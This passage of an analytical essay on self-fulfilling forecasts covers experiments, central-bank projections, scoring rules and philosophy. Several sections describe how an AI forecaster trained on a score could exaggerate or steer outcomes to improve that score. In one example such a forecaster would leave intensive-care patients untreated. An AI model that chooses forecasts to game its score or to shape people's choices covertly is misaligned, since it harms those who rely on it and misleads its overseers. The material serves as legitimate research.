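| 70% | about 5 fewer than after a "high" forecast | about 5 more than after a "low" forecast |
| 90% | 8.09 | 8.78 |

When only two people in ten had to wait, almost everyone waited, whatever the forecast. When nine in ten had to, almost everyone ended up withdrawing. The forecast made a large difference only when seven in ten had to wait, because it was unclear what the others would do. (The bank with $150 withdrawals is close to this version, since it needs two thirds of its depositors to wait.) Four of the six groups in this version kept switching between mostly waiting and mostly withdrawing with the forecasts to the end. These groups averaged between 0.4 and 2.1 withdrawals after a low forecast and between 7.8 and 8.5 after a high one.

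A forecast that would come true if everyone believed it can still fail. At 90%, a forecast of calm would have been correct if believed and would have left everyone better off, but only 19% of individual choices matched it. The payoffs help explain why. If the $150 in the earlier example rose until nine of the ten depositors had to wait, a depositor would need to be about 85% sure of the others before waiting became the better choice. A random message is unlikely to make anyone that sure. A forecaster with a long record of being right might do better, but the experiment did not test one.

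The other two groups at 70% show how a forecaster can lose this influence. Both followed the forecasts at first, but during two early spells of low forecasts, too many people kept withdrawing for the forecasts to come true. People had stopped responding to the forecasts by round 20 in one group and round 26 in the other, and nearly everybody withdrew every time after that. Later forecasts of calm no longer helped, even though calm was still as possible as it had been at the start.

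In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019) found that groups will also follow forecasts to a worse outcome. In their experiment, each firm was more productive when the other firms employed more people, so employment could settle at a high or a low level, and profits were lower at the low level. Groups still coordinated on announcements unrelated to anything real, though some settled at one level and stayed there. This is evidence that a benign choice of forecast can help a group and that a careless or hostile choice can harm it.

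### When people can watch each other, or want different things

An earlier experiment shows how much the setting matters. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up a market with five buyers and five sellers in which a high or a low price could be self-fulfilling. If the price reached 150, the goods became more valuable to the buyers and more costly to the sellers, which justified the high price. Otherwise, lower values and costs applied and justified a low price. Before each trading period, the experimenters flipped a coin in front of everyone and announced that the forecast was either high or low.

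In one version, the traders submitted their bids and offers at the same time, without seeing anyone else's, and a single price then cleared the market. The price followed the coin every time. In the other version, traders could see bids and offers as they came in, and the price followed the coin only occasionally. People have less need of a forecast of what others will do when they can see what others are doing.

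The difference also arose because some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one. Those who disliked the announced outcome had a motive to push the price the other way, and in the live market they could try. Nobody could have said which forecast was the benign one in Duffy and Fisher's market without deciding whose profits mattered more, whereas in the bank all ten depositors are better off with calm than with a run.

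When the experimenters replaced "high" and "low" with "sunshine" and "rain", the announcements no longer coordinated the traders. The coin carried as much information as before, but traders could no longer be sure that everyone would link each word to the same price.

### False popularity

A popularity ranking works like a forecast of what other people will choose. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested whether showing people a false ranking could make it true. On their website, more than 12,000 people could listen to songs by unknown bands, see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and download the ones they liked. For some visitors, the researchers inverted the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular. After that, the counts grew with real downloads.

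For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. Visitors downloaded songs more often if the false ranking had moved them up, and less often if it had moved them down. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, because the very best songs climbed back over time. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its eventual popularity, and it led visitors to download fewer songs overall.

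The partial recovery makes sense because a listener gains little from matching other people's choices. The ranking mostly affects which songs people try, and they can then judge the songs for themselves. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such judgements can eventually lead a better option to overtake the favourite. If enough people resist the crowd and choose the better option, its popularity rises, which gives the next people a reason to choose it too. A bank run has no such correction, because a depositor who leaves her money in gets nothing, and her loss gives the others another reason to withdraw.

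### Central banks that publish a helpful projection

The forecasts in the experiments above were random or deliberately wrong. *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections* (Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi, 2023) studies a forecaster who tries to help, so it is the closest available test of a forecast chosen with good intentions.

The experiment, run in Berlin, used 24 small simulated economies with seven people in each. In the main part, six of the seven acted as professional forecasters, who predicted the next period's inflation and earned more the closer they came. Their median prediction affected the economy, so inflation rose when they expected it to be higher. The seventh person, who had forecast best in eight opening rounds, acted as the central bank's forecaster.

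Six economies were assigned to each of four arrangements. In the first, the control, the central bank published nothing. In the second, the bank's human forecaster published a projection every period before the others made their predictions. In the third, a computer algorithm did this. In the fourth, the published projection was at first a random number between −5% and 5%.

Each human forecaster saw two figures before choosing what to publish. The first was the most accurate projection, which a computer found by trying many projections in a model of the economy and picking the one closest to the inflation that would follow its publication (a search for a fixed point). The second was the level of expected inflation that would bring actual inflation straight to the central bank's target. Ahrens and colleagues call a projection "strategic" if it lies between the two. The human forecasters were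 paid either for keeping inflation near the target or for being believed, and they did not know which until the end. In normal times they moved about 35% of the way from the first figure to the second on average, while the algorithm moved about 80% of the way.

The professional forecasters knew that the central bank had a target and extra information. They did not know what the target was, and nobody told them that the projections would lean towards it. This is relevant to whether the projections were manipulative.

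The forecasters clearly responded to the projections. A one-point rise in the human central banker's projection typically raised a forecaster's own prediction by about 0.8 points, and the effect was statistically detectable in 69% of forecasters. The algorithm's typical effect was larger, about 1.4 points, but detectable in only 31%. That lower share need not mean that people trusted the algorithm less, because the algorithm often published exactly the target, which left little variation for detecting a response. People's own predictions also stayed about as close to the algorithm's projections as to the human's.

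Inflation also became much more stable. Its average squared distance from the target was 1.61 when the central bank published nothing, 0.53 with a human's projections and 0.41 with the algorithm's. With random projections it was 1.13, and the difference from the control group could be due to chance. In the economies with strategic projections, inflation took about five periods on average to come within a quarter of a point of the target, and in the others it took about three times as long. Published projections had to be plausible to stabilize inflation, whereas people in the bank experiment had followed forecasts they knew to be random. One possible reason is that the bank's random forecasts were always one of two outcomes the group could reach, while most numbers between −5% and 5% were far from any value inflation could take next.

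### The accurate projection that made things worse

Near the end, the researchers hit every economy with four bad shocks in a row, strong enough to push interest rates to zero. A central bank normally fights a recession by cutting rates, but at zero it can't cut any further. If people then expect prices to fall, they spend less and prices fall further, which economists call a deflationary spiral. By then, the economies that had received random projections were getting the algorithm's instead.

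Three of the six economies without projections fell into a spiral, compared with two of the 18 with strategic projections. Of those two, one had a human forecaster and the other had previously received random projections. No economy that used the algorithm throughout fell into a spiral. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so with so few economies the result is only suggestive.

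The spiral under a human forecaster is the most telling case, because that central banker was the only one of the six who stopped shading the projections during the recession and published the accurate figure. The figure showed a spiral ahead, and one followed. Ahrens and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if everyone had fully believed the projections. All the recessions ended in a spiral when the simulated central bank published the accurate figure, and none did when it used the algorithm. The startup forecaster who keeps correcting for the investors' reaction ends up at 0.1 in much the same way.

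But these strategic projections were not always true forecasts. When inflation was already near the target, the algorithm announced the target, which could come true. In the recession, it announced a figure halfway between the target and the last observed inflation rate if inflation was falling, and a figure closer to the target if inflation was rising, whether or not inflation was likely to reach that figure in the next period. An AI limited to forecasts that would come true could not have published all of these, just as it could not have sent the pupils in Pakistan the ambitious marks. It might have been able to say truthfully that inflation would return to the target within, say, two years, if saying so was enough to make it happen. The experiment tested only forecasts for the next period, so we don't know whether a longer forecast would have worked as well.

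Shading also reduced credibility when the projections missed. Ahrens and colleagues measured credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how close the professional forecasters' own predictions came to the published figure. The algorithm's credibility fell from about 0.9 in normal times to 0.5 in the recession. More generally, the larger the error in the last projection, the less likely people were to adopt the next one. But in the economies that had seen random projections, credibility recovered from about zero to 0.4 once the algorithm took over, even though this happened in the middle of a crisis.

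It is hard to say how long a real central bank could keep this up, because the main part of the experiment lasted 29 periods and its participants, mostly students, had no newspapers or rival forecasters to point out that the projections always leaned the same way. Ahrens and colleagues note that no central bank would risk its reputation on an untested form of strategic deception. They conclude that a central bank shouldn't give up all shading for the sake of full credibility, but in their data the shading works only while people believe the projections.

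### Moore's Law as a shared schedule

Moore's Law is the best-known forecast that became a target for a whole industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and the number kept growing at roughly that pace for decades.

The industry had good reason to treat the forecast as a schedule. Making a new generation of chips takes lithography machines, chemicals, design software and factories from many firms. A supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to, and one that is two years late loses its customers. Because the doubling time was widely known, each firm knew when to expect the others to be ready. From the 1990s, the industry also published roadmaps that set out what each part of the process would have to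 achieve by which year.

Nobody knows how much of the progress came from the forecast, because there is no comparable chip industry that planned around a different one. The number of components on a chip was already doubling quickly when Moore made his prediction, so he was partly describing an existing trend. Competition would also have pushed firms to improve their chips without an agreed schedule. But a forecast of somewhat slower doubling would plausibly also have come true if everyone had planned for it, in which case Moore's forecast helped determine which of several possible paces the industry followed.

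Forecasts of AI progress may now have a similar effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that models that project AI progress from trends in computing power increasingly shape expectations and investment. If a forecast of rapid progress attracts the money that rapid progress requires, it is partly self-fulfilling, whether or not the forecaster intended it.

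### Forecasts that belief cannot make true

The doubling of components eventually slowed, although much of the industry had good reason to want it to continue. Transistors had become so small that each further reduction in size was harder and more expensive, and a shared expectation could not change that.

The bank has a similar limit. Suppose its investment turns out badly, so that money left in it grows by only a fifth instead of doubling. A depositor now gets $120 by waiting, even if all nine others wait too, but $150 by withdrawing. Everyone should therefore withdraw, no matter what they expect the others to do. "Nobody will withdraw" is no longer a fixed point, and a forecaster who announces it will be wrong even if every depositor believes it at first. A reassuring forecast can save a sound bank from a panic, but it can't save this one, and depositors who wait because of it will lose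 money to those who withdraw.

A forecast also fails if people gain by ignoring it when everyone else complies. In a drought, for example, each household in a town might prefer to water its garden however much water its neighbours use. A forecast that everyone will save water gives nobody a reason to save any, and people who believe it may worry less about watering their own gardens. The town would need a rule or a price to get people to save water. A sound bank's depositors don't need either to stay calm, because each of them does best by staying calm once they expect the others to.

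## What decides which of several true forecasts gets announced

When either forecast would come true, a forecaster who cares only about being right has no reason to predict calm at a sound bank rather than a run, or to tell the founder 0.9 rather than 0.1. Something other than honesty has to decide the choice. In a trained AI, that is most likely the formula its designers use to grade its forecasts.

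### What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. Under squared error, a common scoring rule, an AI that announces p has a loss of (1 − p)² if the startup succeeds and p² if it fails. Squared error is strictly proper, which means that when forecasts do not affect events, only an honest report minimises the expected loss. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21 if it announces 0.3, and a higher one if it announces anything else.

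When the announcement itself changes the chance of success to g(p), the expected loss is

g(p)(1 − g(p)) + (p − g(p))².

The first term is the loss from uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the loss from inaccuracy. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the second. One with influence can also reduce the first, by making the outcome more certain. For the startup, the figures are:

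| Announced probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability afterwards | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Loss from uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0.213 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| Loss from inaccuracy | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Total expected loss | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, although the founder is nine times as likely to succeed after the second, because squared error scores a likely failure the same as an equally likely success. The forecast of 0.8 is just as honest but has a higher loss because it leaves the outcome less certain. Announcing 0 or 1 gives the lowest losses, although both forecasts are wrong. Announcing 0 instead of 0.1 lowers the founder's chance from 0.10 to 0.05. The forecast is then off by five percentage points, which adds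 0.0025 to the expected loss, but the greater certainty of failure reduces it by 0.0425.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that these results hold beyond a single example. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of a true forecast is a strictly convex function of p, so its graph curves upwards like a hanging chain. A point between two others on such a curve lies below the line joining them, so it cannot be higher than both. When a yes-or-no question has several true forecasts, the one with the best expected score is therefore always the highest or the lowest.

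Usually, though, the forecast with the best score is not true. If the AI moves its announcement slightly away from a true forecast, the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the move, so it is negligible at first, while the uncertainty changes in direct proportion to the move. Lowering the startup's forecast from 0.10 to 0.09 adds about 0.00003 to the loss through inaccuracy and subtracts about 0.004 by making failure more certain. With squared error, some small move improves the score unless the outcome does not respond to the forecast or the true forecast is exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the probability that a forecast short of complete certainty is both true and best-scoring is zero.

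The problem can arise even when there is only one true forecast and the reaction to it is weak. If an event's only true forecast is 0.7 and its response function has a slope of 0.2, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.77, but the actual probability after it is announced is 0.71. That slope is about as steep as the response of the pupils in Pakistan to their announced marks. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated response functions, the best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by an average straight-line distance of 0.10.

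Whether the forecast with the best score also leads to a good outcome depends on incidental details of the response function. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and the true forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With the response function in this example, an AI that minimised expected squared error would announce that a run is certain, which would make one about 95% likely. The expected loss from that announcement is 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best forecast that would keep a run unlikely.

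The founder would do better under the logarithmic score, which is also the usual measure for training language models. The forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so announcing 0 and being wrong brings an infinite loss. For the startup, the best announcement is about 0.975, which makes the true chance of success about 0.944. The forecast is still exaggerated, but now towards success. The logarithmic score does not inherently favour success, and a differently shaped response function could have reversed the result.

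Maximising the score can also do harm when no available forecast would come true. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other leaves it at 90%, so every forecast is wrong. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger the extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any higher forecast. A forecaster who maximises the score would therefore leave these patients without treatment that could save most of them.

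### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, designers can find a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how steeply people react to the forecast. But the penalty for a given misreport then has to vary enormously from one probability to another, so a model trained this way might report less accurately around one half than around two thirds. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Even when the method works, the highest or the lowest of the true forecasts still scores best.

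*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) proves a related impossibility result and offers a way round it. Ordinary proper scores fail because some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, and a forecaster can gain by steering towards the easy ones. Boeken instead scores the forecaster on the difference between its loss and the loss of somebody who knew g(p), the true probability after p is announced. With squared error, this difference is (p − g(p))². It is zero for every true forecast and positive for every false one, so the forecaster gains nothing by announcing 0 instead of 0.1.

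This is as close as a score can come to measuring accuracy alone, and it gives no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, or either to 0.8. It is also hard to apply to a single founder, because her success or failure does not show whether her chance was 0.9. The designers would need to estimate g(p) from several comparable startups that received the same forecast.

Developers could instead put a preference into the score, for example by subtracting a small bonus from the AI's loss whenever a startup succeeds. If forecasts do not affect events, the rule remains strictly proper, because the figure the AI announces has no effect on whether it receives the bonus. If forecasts do affect events, even a tiny bonus breaks the tie between 0.1 and 0.9 in the founder's favour, and a tiny penalty for success would break it the other way. A developer can therefore truthfully call a scoring rule strictly proper even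 if it contains a preference for almost any outcome. The bonus also does not stop the AI from exaggerating, since announcing 1 would still score better than announcing 0.9.

### Training that leaves out the forecast's effect

So far the AI's forecasts have minimised the expected loss, taking into account their own effect on events. The literature on performative prediction calls such forecasts performatively optimal. A performatively stable forecast only has to minimise the expected loss under the probability it produces, with that probability held fixed. An announcement of 0.9 is stable because it produces a chance of 0.9, but an announcement of 1 is not, because it produces a chance of 0.95, for which 0.95 would have been a better forecast.

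Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast passes if and only if it is a fixed point. The name is confusing here because it applies even to the unstable fixed point at 0.8.

Engineers can reach a fixed point by repeated retraining, in which they fit each new model to the results of the last one as if its forecasts had not influenced them. For the startup, this amounts to repeatedly correcting the forecast for the investors' reaction. Retraining leads to 0.1 whenever the first model's forecast is below 0.8, which includes the case where that model was fitted to startups that received no forecast. If the first forecast were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the founder would end up with the bad forecast four times in five. In Hudson's hospital, retraining would never settle, because a forecast of 90% lowers the risk to 20% and a forecast of 20% raises it back to 90%.

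Most modern models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. That direction depends on the derivative of the loss. For squared error with the forecast's influence included, the derivative of the expected loss is

2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p),

where g′(p) is the slope of the response function. The first part shrinks as the announcement approaches the actual probability. The second part comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome, and it is what pushes the forecast towards 0 or 1. At 0.9, the first part is zero and the second is about −0.63, so the loss falls as the announcement rises and training would carry the forecast past the truth.

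A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as constant when computing the derivative. If the code treats the outcome this way, the second part of the derivative disappears, and the rest is zero only at fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training on observed outcomes already has this effect. The code receives a 1 if the startup succeeded or a 0 if it failed, and nothing in the code links that number to the forecast that helped bring it about.

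Treutlein and Hudson regard such a forecaster as safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports what it believes and does not choose among the true forecasts to serve any goal. Which one it announces depends on where its search starts and on the details of that search. They do not call it safe, since the search can still lead to a bad fixed point, such as the founder's 0.1.

A prediction market works in a similar way. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market that publishes an average of many traders' forecasts and pays each trader by a proper scoring rule. A trader with little weight in the average can barely move the published forecast, so their payment depends almost entirely on their accuracy. The market then settles close to a fixed point, but the traders' accuracy does not determine which one.

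### How effects on the outcome can still come in

A stop-gradient controls only how the training code computes each adjustment. Hudson lists four ways a model could still come to choose forecasts for their effects.

One possibility is that the model runs its own search. It might consider several announcements, estimate how each would score once people had reacted, and give the one with the best expected score. Designers could build in this search, or the model could learn it because searching helps with difficult questions. In the startup example, a thorough search would again arrive at 0 or 1.

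Selection outside gradient descent could have the same effect without any search inside the model. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of its forecaster, releases each to a different group of founders, and keeps the version with the best record. A version that forecasts 0 for founders like this one has an average loss of 0.05, while one that forecasts 0.1 has an average loss of 0.09. The company would keep the first, even though every version learned with a stop-gradient. Customers who move to whichever forecasting service has the best record select for the same thing. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which engineers search over training methods and keep the one with the best accumulated score. They add that some reinforcement learning methods produce the effect directly, because they treat the forecast as an action and reinforce actions that score well.

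Hudson's third route is generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training data. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a model trained only on historical records, which its forecasts could not have affected. They call a model "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its forecasts and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. On historical records, both kinds can make the same forecasts and have the same loss, so training favours neither, and they would differ only after release. Rubi and Johannes think full blindness would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to train for it reliably.

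Developers might one day build powerful models without using gradients, and results about stop-gradients would not apply to those models.

Hudson does not say how likely any of these routes is. Selection by track record seems the hardest to rule out, because it only requires a company or its customers to prefer the forecaster that has done best. A model selected this way, or one that searches for the best expected score, would come to favour predictable outcomes. This would help the founder only when the predictable outcome was also the successful one.

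### Choosing a true forecast on purpose

To make a deliberate benign choice, the AI first finds the set of fixed points, then announces the one with the highest value of V, a function that scores each forecast by how good its outcome would be. If V for the startup is the chance of success, the AI announces 0.9. For the newspaper's bank, V would fall as the probability of a run rises, so the AI would announce 0.1.

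The AI may only announce a forecast that would come true, so it gives up some of the good it could do. Announcing 1 would raise the founder's chance to 0.95, but the forecast would then be false. This makes a benign choice different from the bonus for success, which lets the AI trade some accuracy for a better outcome.

Some proposals already include a limited form of choosing by outcome. In Heitzig's description of the Scientist AI design, code outside the predictive model may have to choose between several true forecasts, and one proposed criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

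Whether announcing the forecast with the best outcome reduces accuracy depends on what "accuracy" means. If it means that the announced probability matches the actual one, the choice never reduces accuracy, because every candidate is a fixed point. If it means a low expected squared error, the effect depends on the candidates. Choosing 0.9 over 0.1 makes no difference, since each has an expected squared error of 0.09. If the better forecast were 0.95 instead, choosing it would lower the expected error.

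But suppose the true forecasts for another startup are 0.1 and 0.7. The expected squared error is 0.09 at the first and 0.21 at the second. Across a hundred such startups, announcing 0.7 would lead to about 70 successes instead of 10 and raise the total expected loss from 9 to 21. Both forecasts are equally honest, but an outcome with a 70% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. A company that judged its AI by squared error would rank the benign forecaster, which announces 0.7, as the worse one and might replace it. To reverse that ranking, the company would need to add a bonus of more than 0.2 for each success.

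A similar misunderstanding could lead people to stop trusting the AI. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* studies groups whose members decide whether to trust a forecast based on how accurate earlier ones were. If people count a forecast of 0.7 as wrong whenever the startup fails, and a forecast of 0.1 as wrong whenever it succeeds, the benign forecaster will seem to be wrong three times in ten and a forecaster who announces 0.1 only once in ten. People who then stopped trusting the benign forecaster would react less to its next announcement. That would change the response function, and 0.7 might no longer be true.

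### When the chosen forecast does not hold

The AI can only estimate g imperfectly, so announcing an unstable fixed point is risky, though the damage may take time to appear. If the AI announces 0.79 instead of 0.8, the founder's actual chance is about 0.788, so the first forecast is nearly right. But the error grows if the AI publishes regular updates, or if investors keep reacting to one another's reactions. After ten rounds of correction the figure has fallen to 0.74, and it then falls faster until it approaches 0.1. The AI has no reason to choose 0.8 here, since 0.9 is both better and stable, but on other questions the best true forecast could be an unstable one.

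Stability protects against a small error in the announcement, but not necessarily against an error in the AI's estimate of how people react. In the startup formula, the actual probability exceeds the announced one by less than half a percentage point everywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. If the investors were a little more cautious than the AI thought, so that the founder's chance after any announcement was one percentage point lower than the formula gives, no forecast near 0.8 or 0.9 would be true. An announcement of 0.9 would still be a good forecast if the AI made it only once, since the actual chance would be 0.89. But if the AI kept revising its forecast to match the result, the figure would fall until it reached about 0.08.

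Other response functions leave more room for error, including the one for the bank in the experiments. If the forecast is that nobody will withdraw, each depositor is better off waiting even if two or three people panic. Before choosing a forecast for its good outcome, an AI would do well to check how wrong its estimate of people's reactions could be with the forecast still coming true.

### How much influence the choice gives

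The AI's influence grows quickly with the number of questions. If n questions do not affect one another and each has two stable true forecasts, the AI can choose among 2^n combinations of forecasts. That is 1,024 combinations for ten questions and more than a million for twenty. With twenty founders like the one in the example, the AI could bring about an average of 2 successes by telling each founder that their chance of success is 0.1, or 18 by telling each that it is 0.9. It could also favour particular founders, industries or regions. Anyone who checked the forecasts for accuracy would find nothing wrong with any of these combinations.

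Only questions with two stable true forecasts add to the number of combinations of forecasts an AI can choose from, and such questions may be uncommon. But if an AI answers 1,000 questions and just 20 of them have two stable true forecasts, there are still about a million combinations. A widely used forecaster would therefore have a great deal of choice even if only a small share of responses were steep.

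The count also assumes that the AI treats the questions separately. Rubi and Johannes call a forecaster myopic if it considers only the accuracy of the forecast it is making, and non-myopic if it also considers how that forecast affects its other forecasts. A non-myopic AI could give one founder a forecast of 0.1 because her failure would make later questions about her industry easier to answer, even if 0.9 had the same expected loss on the question she asked.

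When the questions do affect one another, there may be fewer than 2^n combinations. Two startups competing for the same investor might have only two true pairs of forecasts, 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, or the reverse. Two firms that each need the other's product might also have only two, with both at 0.9 or both at 0.1. An AI that handled the two firms' questions one at a time could get stuck at the worse pair. With the second firm's forecast fixed at 0.1, the only true forecast for the first would be 0.1, so the AI would have to change both together to reach 0.9.

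## The argument for announcing the best of the true forecasts

The attraction of a benign choice is that it appears to cost nothing in truth. The central bankers in Berlin had to shade their projections to steady inflation, but an AI that tells the founder 0.9 instead of 0.1 is only choosing between accurate figures, and it has to choose somehow. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Each candidate forecast would be accurate if the forecaster announced it.
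2. The forecaster has to announce one of the candidates or say nothing, and each of these options leads to some outcome.
3. The evidence does not favour one candidate over the others.
4. When accuracy and evidence leave a choice open, the forecaster may settle it by comparing outcomes.
5. The forecaster may therefore announce the candidate with the best outcome, unless silence would be better still.

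By this argument, an AI may announce the true forecast with the best outcome, but it doesn't have to. Anyone who thinks a forecaster ought to help when helping requires no sacrifice can replace "may" with "should".

Premise 1 applies to each forecast separately. Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013) in which Emily sees a child playing in front of her while five more children, who can read her mind, are in a nearby house. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all five will come out to play. Otherwise each will toss a coin to decide whether to come out. If Emily believes her eyes and gives each of the five an even chance, her average squared error across the six beliefs is about 0.21. If she denies what she sees and expects all five to come out, it is about 0.17. A forecaster that wanted the lowest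 total error would therefore say something plainly false to make its other forecasts easier, which Premise 1 rules out.

Further research on the startup's product or market would not undermine premise 3, because it would only improve the AI's estimate of the response function. If the fixed points really are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, no fact about the business shows which of them is the right answer, because that depends on which one the AI announces. The premise doesn't require the more general view that the same evidence can permit different beliefs about ordinary questions. Jackson (2026) defends that view in *The Case for Epistemic Options* and concedes that most philosophers reject it.

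Marxen has another case that seems to count against premise 3. Sony will do well in a mathematics course if he first does some unpleasant preparation, and he will do it unless he becomes too pessimistic. Marxen thinks Sony should put the probability of doing badly at 0.5, because his record supports that figure, even though being certain of failure would be more accurate, because it would stop him from preparing. So the evidence seems to pick out a figure. But that figure, like the founder's 0.4, describes what will happen if nobody tells Sony anything. If an AI announced 0.5 and he believed it, he would not be pessimistic enough to skip the preparation, so he would probably do well and the forecast would be wrong. Premise 3 only has to hold among forecasts that would still be accurate after people had heard them.

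### Choosing what to believe

Most of the philosophy on this subject concerns one person whose belief will make itself true. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), David Velleman holds that deciding to do something is forming the belief that you will do it. The belief comes true because people want to know what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect. On this view, a woman torn between going to bed and staying up to read would be right whichever she came to believe she would do. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, quotes Velleman's definition of epistemic freedom as the ability to assert any of several statements that contradict one another "without risk of being wrong".

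This freedom does not require an undetermined future. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* explain that Velleman distinguishes whether the laws of nature leave more than one future possible from whether more than one description of the future would be correct if somebody gave it. Several descriptions can meet that condition even if only one future is possible. A trained AI's code may make it certain that it will announce 0.1, but the forecast of 0.9 would still have come true if the AI had announced it. Its developers therefore cannot defend 0.1 by saying that, given their software, it was always going to be the right answer.

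Greaves asked a similar question about degrees of belief. In one of her cases, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him so that his chance of landing safely always equals his degree of belief that he will. His response function is the diagonal, so every figure from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Squared error favours certainty here too, but it scores certainty of landing safely and certainty of falling equally. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, whose reply to such cases Marxen discusses, deny that a belief deserves any credit for making itself accurate. If they are right, accuracy does not even favour the two extremes over the figures between them. Either way, the man's only reason to expect success rather than failure is that he would rather not fall.

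Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that when a belief would fulfil itself, people ought to believe whatever would be best if true. Suppose an eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if you expect to become a millionaire. You can't work out whether you will become one by weighing the evidence, because the answer depends on what you conclude. Velleman would say that you may believe whichever you like, since you will be right either way. Antill objects that being right either way gives you no reason to believe that you will be a millionaire, because it supports the opposite belief equally well.

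Antill's solution is to decide what will happen instead of predicting it. A diner knows what she will have for dinner because she ordered it, and her reasons for ordering it were about how good the dish would be. Antill calls these reasons "optimistic" because they show that the thing believed would be good. "Pragmatic" reasons show only that having the belief would be good, for example because it is comforting. An optimistic reason can lead to knowledge if the person controls the outcome, as the diner does. Antill thinks someone who learns that a belief would fulfil itself has enough control for this, but admits to having no decisive argument, since the millionaire, not the believer, hands over the money.

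Fernandes raises a different objection, which she also finds in Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya. The fact that a belief would be justified once someone held it does not justify them in forming it. In her version of a case from Langton, a boy called Carlo gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Before he has formed any such belief, he has no evidence that he will get a toy bear rather than a train, and expecting whichever he would prefer is wishful thinking. Fernandes thinks this remains true even if Carlo knows what his mother is doing.

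The objection is serious for beliefs but much less so for announcements. Carlo has to form a belief without evidence, whereas the AI has to choose what to say, and speaking is an action, which people often choose for its consequences. The AI already has evidence for everything it needs to know, which is that the founder's chance will be 0.9 if it announces 0.9 and 0.1 if it announces 0.1. Once it has settled on 0.9, it can predict its own announcement and the reaction, so it has good evidence for 0.9 before it speaks. The argument for announcing the best forecast can therefore succeed even if nobody may believe something because they want it to be true.

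### Choosing what other people believe

An announcement, unlike a private belief, also leads other people to form beliefs. One of Velleman's examples does involve another person's conduct. A nurse will take a patient wherever a doctor predicts. Velleman holds that the doctor would be correct in predicting any of several places, even if the total evidence proves that the patient will end up in one particular place. But the example seems innocent largely because doctors direct nurses, and the nurse presumably hears the prediction as an instruction. The AI has no such authority over investors, who hear its forecast as information.

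Antill says that a teacher ought to believe her pupils will do well in a test, because doing well would be good for them. This case is closer to the startup case, since the benefit goes to someone other than the believer. But the teacher forms only her own belief, which helps the pupils by changing how she teaches and doesn't require them to believe anything.

The investors have ordinary evidence for the figure of 0.9, because a reliable forecaster has announced it, and their belief in it is true. But they have no part in the choice between 0.9 and 0.1. Antill's diner orders only for herself, whereas the AI chooses for all the investors, and neither Velleman's argument nor Antill's shows that it may do so.

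Sometimes the people concerned could give the AI permission. The student with the entrance examination could ask for the most encouraging forecast that would come true. She would have made the important choice herself, and she is also the main person who benefits if she passes. The founder could ask for the same thing, but she can't give permission for her investors, or for a competitor who never hears the forecast and loses customers because of it.

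### Silence and fixed defaults

Saying nothing also leads to an outcome, though someone who doubts that the AI may choose for other people might prefer it. If the AI stays silent, the founder's chance is 0.4, which is higher than after the worst true forecast and lower than after the best. Antill similarly points out that in the millionaire case, someone who suspends judgement doesn't believe that they will be a millionaire, so they don't get the money.

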